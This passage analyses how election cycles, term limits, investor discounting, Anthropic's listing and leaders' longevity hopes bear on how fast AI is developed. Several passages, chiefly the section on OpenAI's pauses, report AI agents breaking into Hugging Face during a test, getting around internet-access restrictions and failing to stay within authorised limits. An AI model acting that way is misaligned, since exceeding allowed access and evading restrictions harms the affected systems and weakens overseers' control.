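Like flood defences, AI safety protects everyone at once, and when it works, there is no disaster for voters to notice. If voters treat it as they treat flood defences, a politician has little to gain from it before an accident, however long their term.

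A highly visible disaster can change that, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named them as their top concern, although some of the fall was because residents were asked for one concern instead of two.

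### Term limits and secure autocrats

Term limits make it possible to compare politicians who do the same job but differ in whether they can run again. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) studied American governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending rose when a Democratic governor could not run again. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) studied state environmental spending from 1960 to 2000. They found that governors who could run again spent more on the environment than term-limited governors in states with many environmentally minded voters, and less in states with few.

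Elections moved environmental policy towards what voters wanted, which was sometimes more protection. A leader in a final term may rush to finish things before leaving, but is also free to take precautions that voters would have punished.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that an autocrat who expects to stay in power has reason to leave people enough wealth to invest, because the results can be taxed later. An autocrat who may fall next month does better to take everything now. Suppose a ruler can seize a factory worth £100 or collect £10 a year in tax from it, starting next year. With a 3% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance of being overthrown, the future taxes are worth about £119, so the ruler leaves the factory alone. If the yearly chance is 25%, they are worth about £27, so the ruler gains more by seizing it.

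In support of this argument, Olson and several colleagues found in 1996 that property rights were more secure under autocrats who had ruled for longer. But this may be because autocrats who govern well survive longer. There are also counterexamples. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for 32 years and impoverished it, and Mao Zedong was in little danger of losing power when he launched the Great Leap Forward, whose rushed production targets contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions.

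De Haan and colleagues found that deficits rose around elections in non-democracies as well as democracies. Dubois lists studies that found similar cycles in Egypt, Malaysia and China, and explains that even authoritarian leaders need enough popularity to avoid removal.

### The Trump administration

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within days signed an order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. His administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. His term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again.

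A fixed departure date affects the waiting rule differently from a steady yearly chance of losing office. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 3% discount rate and no deadline, a leader would wait just over seven years, until the risk had fallen to 23%. A leader who must leave in two years, and gains only from a launch while in office, would launch just before leaving, at a risk of about 40%.

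This simple model predicts a rush at the end of a term, but the Trump administration favoured speed from its first week. That timing fits rivalry with China or a belief in AI's benefits better than it fits a deadline. However, data centres take years to build, so a president who wanted results by 2029 would also have to start early. And private companies, not the president, decide when to release their systems.

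In late September 2026, the Associated Press quoted Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company should monitor the abilities and behaviour of its most advanced models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

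The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method. The four commitments have no dates. An executive order issued the same day sets a 60-day deadline for proposing a federal definition of "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

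The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, when it could reassure worried voters without forcing anyone to slow down. The timing fits an electoral motive, but the accord also followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Companies might also have signed to prevent stricter laws, and all three factors could have contributed.

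The main duties in some state laws start only after the terms of the politicians who passed them end. Illinois, for example, won't require audits of AI developers until 2028, but the governor signed the law in a term that ends in January 2027. Starting late makes a law easier to pass because the burden falls on a later government, or on the same governor after another election. But companies also need time to prepare, and there are still few qualified auditors, so a late start doesn't by itself show short-term thinking.

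### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Two networks funded largely by people in the technology industry fought over AI policy in the midterms. Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results:

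| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Competitive races are more informative. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, and the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine. Most of the groups' money probably came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the count is only a rough guide to the influence of AI money.

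Leading the Future's $8 million helped to defeat Alex Bores, a prominent supporter of regulation who designed New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But his defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees. Leading the Future and its allies later spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

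By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. In another exit poll, reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% said AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. That probably overstates how many votes AI changed. People can call an issue important when asked about it directly and still vote as they would have anyway. In polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among their concerns, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

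Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that successful Democrats in Ohio and Texas campaigned on the issue. They also describe a strong national swing against Republicans, so we can't tell from the results how the same candidates would have done without AI as an issue.

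The midterms show that voters' short-term concerns can slow AI down. HR NEWS attributes opposition to data centres more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about the technology. Higher bills, like job losses, may come years before any new medicines, so an impatient voter has good reason to oppose a data centre. The usual argument that short terms favour fast AI development depends on voters seeing the benefits before the harms.

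Voters also seem to have influenced some politicians more than campaign money did. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. NDTV Profit quotes a former adviser to President Biden who expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

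Strict laws may still not follow. A bill generally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. Blocking a law therefore takes far fewer allies than passing one, so campaign money can still help opponents of regulation.

### China's targets and Xi Jinping's tenure

Xi Jinping, by contrast, faces no popular election. He has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 China removed the two-term limit on its presidency. If Olson is right, Xi should be more willing than an American president to wait for safer AI.

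China has set both distant and near targets for AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a horizon of thirteen years, which is much longer than any American president's term. A policy of August 2025 called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The 2027 deadline was only about two years away and falls in the year of the next party congress, where the party chooses its leaders. But a government could pursue these adoption targets while being very careful about transformative AI.

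The officials who carry out such plans may have much shorter horizons than Xi. A 2009 study by Gang Guo, which Dubois cites, found that spending by Chinese counties grew fastest in a leader's third and fourth years in office, when it could help the leader win promotion. A national target for 2030 could likewise press a local official to show results before moving to the next job.

The United States and China both want to develop AI quickly, although the American president has to leave office in 2029 and Xi Jinping has no fixed end to his rule. This is weak evidence that terms of office aren't the main cause of the speed. The two countries differ in many other ways, and each is responding to the other, so a short American horizon could make China hurry even if Xi were patient.

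### Separating elections from other causes

Rivalry, lobbying and belief in AI's benefits could all produce fast development without any help from the electoral calendar. The explanations differ in when they predict that policy will change:

| Explanation | When policy should change |
| --- | --- |
| Elections | As a vote or the end of a term approaches, even if nothing else changes |
| Rivalry with China | After a Chinese advance, or a credible agreement to slow down |
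| Lobbying | When major donors change their demands or withdraw |
| Belief in AI's benefits | When new evidence makes the benefits or dangers look larger |

Elections don't necessarily speed up AI policy. Since most Americans think AI is moving too fast, a government seeking votes might become more cautious before an election and less cautious after it. Klomp (2022), in *Political budget cycles in military expenditures*, points out that it is theoretically unclear whether an approaching election should raise or lower military spending, and the same could be true of AI that governments regard as a weapon.

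American states could provide a better test than the federal government because they elect governors in different years and some governors can't run again. Researchers could compare when governors sign AI laws, how strict the laws are and when their requirements take effect. If governors who face re-election consistently act differently as the vote approaches, while those in their final term do not, national rivalry and general enthusiasm for AI would be poor explanations for the difference.

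Such a study would probably find nothing yet, even if elections mattered. De Haan and colleagues used thirty years of data from more than a hundred countries to measure a budget effect of 0.6% of GDP, and states have been passing AI laws for only a few years. The White House accord offers a smaller but earlier test. If it was mainly meant for the midterms, official interest in it should fade in 2027 and revive before the 2028 presidential election. If the summer's incidents were the main reason for it, the administration should keep pressing companies to appoint their outside auditors through 2027, when there is no national election.

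## Investors, company finance and market prices

Companies decide when to release AI systems, but they build them largely with investors' money. If investors are impatient for returns, companies may hurry regardless of who is in government. Interest rates, studies of listed firms and the AI companies' own finances give some idea of how impatient investors are.

### What interest rates imply about AI

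The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to save, because they won't need the savings if it makes them rich and will never spend them if it kills them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to attract savings. The paper's title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know.

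The Ramsey formula, r = ρ + γg, shows how large the effect could be. If pure time preference (ρ) is 1% and γ is 2, growth (g) of 2% a year gives a real interest rate (r) of 5%, and growth of 10% gives 21%. A yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by roughly the same amount, so a 2% chance combined with 2% growth gives about 7%.

Actual rates have been far lower. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 1.5% when the argument appeared and about 2.5% in 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors expected it far too late.

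These yields are good evidence that investors aren't confident of an AI boom, but they say less about whether investors think one is possible. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year for ten years, and then, with some probability, at 10% for the next twenty. With the same ρ and γ, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
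| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

A 20% chance of the boom adds only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates, because bond prices depend mostly on the futures in which people are still fairly poor and value repayment most. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond matures would add almost exactly as much, because in both cases lenders would get little or no benefit from being repaid.

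With these values, the formula also predicts a real rate of 5% from ordinary growth alone, twice what the bonds paid in 2025. Changes in rates are therefore more informative than the level of rates, but those changes have many causes. The rise since 2023 is larger than a 20% chance of a boom would produce, though heavy government borrowing and central banks' efforts to control inflation could explain all of it.

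Low rates limit how impatient savers can be. If γ is 1 and people expect growth of 1.5%, a real rate of 2.5% leaves 1% for pure time preference and all yearly hazards combined.

### Objections and later tests

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on rates depends on the kind of economic growth AI brings. AI might give people more of what they already buy, in which case extra money would soon matter less to them and they would have less reason to save. But it might also make possible things that nobody can buy today, such as treatments for ageing. Someone who expected to be able to buy another fifty years of life in 2045 would have a strong reason to save, so interest rates needn't rise.

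The extinction half of the argument has a different weakness. People who fear doom may not spend their savings, because they will need the money if they are wrong. But there is some evidence that such fears do reduce saving. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod found that people saved less in countries where more of them expected a world war.

Competition for wealth could also raise interest rates, independently of expected growth or catastrophe. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) supposes that whoever is wealthy when transformative AI arrives will control most of its labour, so households compete to hold wealth at that moment. In the model's baseline, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. High rates would then reflect this competition, and the savers might be perfectly patient.

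Economists have tested the interest-rate argument in two ways. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used surveys from many countries and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth, which supports the general theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for the effect of AI itself by tracking American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and to stay lower for weeks. Under the standard theory, this means investors expected less growth after a release or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were few releases to study, and bond markets react to much other news.

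*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up both interest rates and the prices of AI assets. AI asset prices have since risen enormously, but they are still too low to suggest that investors confidently expect transformation. The paper suggests that AI could multiply world output tenfold, from about $100 trillion a year. A company that kept 1% of the extra output as profit would earn $9 trillion a year, about six times the highest estimate of Anthropic's value at its listing price in November 2026.

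### Do stock markets make firms short-sighted?

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a paper published in 2005. Around 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project for the same reason, even if the delay cost the company some value.

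This kind of short-termism slows innovation, because research costs money now and brings in revenue later. It would speed up AI development only if new models paid off quickly, as they do at Anthropic, where models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Safety research brings in little revenue by comparison, so an executive short of an earnings target might cut it first. Short-termism could therefore lead a company to keep developing models quickly while doing less to make them safe.

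Evidence is mixed on whether listed firms invest less than private ones. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found in 2015 that listed American firms invest less than similar private ones and respond less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings. Naomi Feldman and colleagues found from tax returns that listed firms invest more in research.

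Firms that choose to go public differ from those that don't, which makes both results hard to interpret. Shai Bernstein (2015) partly solved this problem by comparing firms that went public with firms that filed to do so but withdrew, often because the market happened to fall. After going public, firms' own inventions became less influential and many of their best inventors left, but the firms also bought more technology from outside. For an AI company, losing experienced researchers could slow both development and safety work.

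Investors often reward spending that pays off only much later. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when the companies announced plans to invest more. In a more extreme example, investors have valued AI companies very highly even though these companies make little or no profit.

### What investors bought in November 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, in the largest listing on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at $83 a share at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, and the operating loss was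 $567 million.

Investors paying that price must be counting on distant profits. If they want a 10% yearly return and the company earns nothing for ten years, it must then earn about $285 billion a year forever to be worth $1.1 trillion now. That profit is more than four times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic has used less cash than its headline losses suggest. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. By June it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI has been much less frugal, with a reported operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion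 in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts.

Anthropic's larger problem is its commitment to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its cash in September, plus what it raised in November, comes to about $237 billion. That covers the next year's payments more than three times over but only about a quarter of the total. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

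A company in this position has to keep growing, however patient its owners are. Some of the commitments are conditional or can be cancelled, but Yeni Şafak puts the firm commitments at $417 billion or more. A long pause in training could leave Anthropic paying for chips it ordered in the expectation of selling better models, though it could still use some of them for safety research or to serve existing customers.

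### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a company's cost of capital, which is the yearly return its investors require, is 10%. If every future profit arrives a year late, the company loses 1 − 1/1.1 of its value, or about 9%. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, the costs of different delays would be:

| Delay | Share of value lost | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| Three months | 2.4% | $26 billion |
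| One year | 9.1% | $100 billion |
| Three years | 25% | $274 billion |

Only part of this loss comes from impatience. Safe government bonds pay much less than 10%, and most of the difference compensates investors for the risk that the company will do badly.

The table also assumes that no customers leave during the delay. In its listing prospectus (Form S-1), Anthropic warned that its precautions might make it progress more slowly than rivals that don't take them. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that released nothing for a year while its rivals carried on would be selling badly outdated products. Permanently losing a fifth of its business would cost about twice as much as the year's delay.

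If every company paused together, each would still lose the 9%, but none would lose customers to the others. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to list its shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. Those conditions would make sense for a company that could afford a delay but feared falling behind.

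The 9% matters more when the company's own estimate of the risk is low. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. By the earlier waiting rule, an actor who discounts at 10% and believes the risk is 25% should wait a year if the year's work would cut the risk to 17.5% or less. If the actor believes the risk is 10%, the work would have to cut it to 1% or less.

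### Losses that shareholders don't bear

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the law doesn't normally make them pay for any further damage the company does. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of adding $200 billion to the value of a $1.1 trillion company, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company and does $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders gain $135 billion on average. The expected damage to other people is $1 trillion, so the release is bad for the world unless its benefits to the public are worth nearly that much.

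Insurance often helps with this problem because insurers charge more to cover dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Extinction is an even harder case for financial markets. Investors may pay less for a company's shares because it risks a lawsuit or a new regulation, but they have little financial reason to do so because it risks killing everyone. If everyone dies, shares in careless and careful companies will be equally worthless, and so will cash. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically. The risk of extinction may persuade people to save less, which is why it should raise interest rates, but it gives them no financial reason to choose the safer company.

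Investors who own several AI companies have a stronger reason to want restraint than those who own only one. They gain nothing when one of their companies takes customers from another, and they lose on all of them if an accident turns the public against the industry. Some AI developers also have a financial interest in their rivals. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* that SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing. These ties give rivals some interest in one another's success, but nobody has shown that the ties slow the race.

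Shareholders couldn't simply order Anthropic to hurry. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders have no voice at all. That should partly reassure anyone worried about impatient investors, but it also means cautious investors can't make the founders slow down.

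Investors still have influence because Anthropic may need more of their money and pays staff partly in shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to humanity could lead some investors to discount the stock. There was little sign of this in November, when Anthropic priced the shares above its planned range of $70 to $78 and they closed 17% higher on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A first-day rise of that size is ordinary for American listings, so it doesn't show that investors welcomed Anthropic's caution. They may not have expected it to cost them much.

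### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, it replaced that promise with safety goals that it would publish and grade itself against. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* blames money. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge in 2023 and around $380 billion by early 2026. At a 10% discount rate, a year's delay would have cost its owners about 9% of the company's value at either time, which was less than $400 million in 2023 and about $35 billion in 2026. Investors with that discount rate therefore had the same reason to object in 2023 as in 2026. By 2026, more money was at stake, it belonged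 to more people, and the competition was probably stronger.

The new policy's promise to pause when Anthropic is far ahead suggests that rivals, rather than impatient investors, drove the change. Investors who merely wanted quick returns would dislike a pause even when the company was far ahead, whereas a company afraid of losing its position would be willing to pause if its lead were large enough. But Anthropic could have chosen the condition because it sounded better than the real reason, since a company that expects never to be far ahead gives up very little by promising to pause when it is. No obvious safety finding prompted the change, and the models had, if anything, become more dangerous.

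Anthropic's later conduct was more mixed. In April it withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release as too dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought this decision could benefit the company in the long run. Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay is better evidence of caution than withholding Mythos, because a company gets little publicity from a model it hasn't trained.

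On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His statement, as reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, includes no deadline or test. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. The 2023 pledge would have protected better against present bias, because it specified in advance when the company had to stop.

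### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI found in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

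Safety findings are the best explanation for these decisions. Each came soon after OpenAI discovered a specific problem, and competitors were still releasing models, so fear of falling behind would have been a reason to carry on. Investors might have disliked the delay, but even an owner who cared only about money might well prefer a short pause to another break-in. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

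The pauses don't show that OpenAI is patient, because a two-week delay costs only about 0.4% of a company's value at a 10% discount rate. Shelving a finished model costs more, but its successor may arrive soon, and thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. A year-long pause while competitors continued would be much stronger evidence of patience.

OpenAI also had no public shareholders at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public in 2026 "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027. If listing makes AI companies less willing to stop, that should show in how OpenAI and Anthropic respond to similar accidents before and after they list. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks who at a listed Anthropic would have the authority to stop work on the next model, and whether outsiders would notice the pause. It distinguishes this from withdrawing a model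 already on sale, which is easier to see but happens only after the model has been built.

### Employees who own shares

Employees of AI companies have also argued for restraint, in the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Many signers may own shares in their employers, and would then bear part of the cost of a slowdown. A one-year delay would cost someone with $5 million of shares about $450,000 at a 10% discount rate. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that value, the delay would be worth it to the shareholder if it lowered their own risk of death by 4.5 percentage points. Richer people usually value their safety more highly, so a smaller reduction might be enough.

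Signing a letter costs an employee far less than a year's delay would, because one signature is very unlikely to cause such a delay. Signing may also improve the employee's reputation among colleagues. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how much money employees would give up for safety, but it does count against the idea that owning shares makes people want AI as fast as possible.

How soon employees can sell their shares will also affect their incentives. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Someone waiting to sell has a reason to dislike any announcement that might lower the price before then, even if they would support a slowdown afterwards. Those dates fall in 2027, so researchers could check whether employees become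 more willing to call for a pause once they have sold.

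## Leaders' ages and hopes for longer life

Some leaders of AI companies and governments hope that technology will let people live much longer. If they expect AI to produce treatments that extend life, they have a reason to hurry that doesn't come from voters or shareholders. Decisions that this hope changed are much harder to find than statements of it, which are common.

Mortality should matter less to the people who run AI companies than to some national leaders. In late 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41, Dario Amodei of Anthropic is 43 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is 50, while Xi Jinping is 73, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Donald Trump is 80. An average American man has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying within a year at 43, and about a 6% chance at 80. Under the waiting rule given earlier, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year of safety work needs to cut that risk by about a quarter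 of a percentage point to be worth the wait for a 43-year-old, and by about five points for an 80-year-old.

### Hopes that depend on AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, most directly links his own survival to technological progress. He expects "longevity escape velocity" by around the early 2030s, when medicine will add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He was 76 when he repeated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), so if progress were delayed by ten years, he could easily die before benefiting from it.

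In 2023 Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. He cited AI's benefits for medicine, but he also argued that anyone who paused might fall behind those who didn't. He works at Google but doesn't decide when it releases its models.

Amodei, who does make such decisions, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate how good AI's effects could be. Financial Express' *AI could make humans live up to 150 years* summarises his medical forecasts, which include a fall of at least 95% in cancer deaths and a possible doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into about ten. But he also wrote that market forces made the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. Someone who believes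 that has little reason to think the cures depend on his own haste.

In July 2025 Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow AI down, because his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

A person can want medical AI quickly and still regret the race to release general-purpose chatbots. Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within a decade. In August he told the *Guardian* that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and make more tools like AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting protein shapes. He thought this might even have led to a cure for cancer.

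### Longevity research without faster AI

*MIT Technology Review* revealed in March 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. OpenAI later worked with Retro on a specialised model for redesigning proteins that can make old cells behave like young ones. The investment shows that Altman takes life extension seriously, but not that he wants general AI to advance faster. If Retro succeeded, he would lose less by waiting. In Bostrom's undiscounted formula, ten extra years would lower the acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left from 19% to about 15%.

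Altman also joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains so that future technology could recover their memories. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. As with cryonics, someone who expected this would lose less by waiting.

The best-known conversation between leaders about longer life took place on 3 September 2025, when a state television microphone picked up Xi and Putin talking as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. According to TRT World's *Hot mic*, Xi said something about being 70 years old these days. Putin's interpreter then said that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal, and Xi mentioned predictions that people could live to 150 this century. Dagens' *Pig organs and gene therapy* notes that the Associated Press was unsure who completed the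 remark about 150. Putin confirmed the conversation later that day. The remarks that reporters have quoted do not mention AI.

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were both 72 when a hot mic caught them discussing organ transplants, and both had suggested they might want to stay in power for years, according to The New York Times' *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*. Russia is also spending about $26 billion on longevity research. RMF24's *Putin wydaje miliardy na drukowanie organów i miniaturowe świnie. Chce żyć wiecznie*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes work on gene therapy, printed tissue and human organs grown in miniature pigs, with the goal of making organ replacement routine by 2030. Dagens calls it speculative to conclude that Putin wants immortality for himself. Even if he does, he is relying mainly on biology rather than AI.

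Putin has connected AI with longer life on other occasions. International Business Times reports that he told an AI conference Russia would use the technology to raise average life expectancy above 80. At the same annual conference in November 2025, he said even 150 years would "always be insufficient", according to Charter 97's *Putin Again Talked About Living To 150 Years Of Age* (2025). But he added that how and why people live matters more than how long, according to Avaz's *Putin o produženju života do 150 godina*.

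A year later, his reasons for developing AI were mostly about national independence. TASS's *IN BRIEF* lists his main statements at the November 2026 conference, including warnings about foreign models that spread foreign values and foreign software that someone could switch off. He also proposed extending Russia's AI strategy to 2036. That is the last year he could remain president under the present constitution, but ten-year plans are common, so the date is very weak evidence of his motives.

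### Amodei asks for more time

Amodei is the strongest counterexample, because he has both the hope and the power to act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he repeats that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that he feels "the urgency personally" because of his father's death and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Yet he argues that companies must slow down. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used even "an extra year or two" for safety research before AI reached critical abilities.

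Someone who values medical progress highly could still support such a delay. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people die in two years. Even if AI would have saved all of them, their number equals the expected deaths from a 1.5% chance of extinction. Counting lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk, which Amodei himself puts at 10% to 25%, by more than 1.5 percentage points.

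He held the same hopes for medicine throughout, so they can't explain why he changed his mind between July 2025 and September 2026. He says he changed it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also thinks extra time is more useful than it was in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In terms of Bostrom's model, he now believes safety work would reduce the risk faster during a delay.

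In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says he entered the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. This is good evidence that the hope influenced his choice of career, though it doesn't show how fast he then wanted to go. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The hope for cures may therefore still limit how much delay he would accept.

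Anthropic's own delays are much shorter than a year or two. The training delay mentioned in its prospectus will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve security and alignment (how well the AI's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

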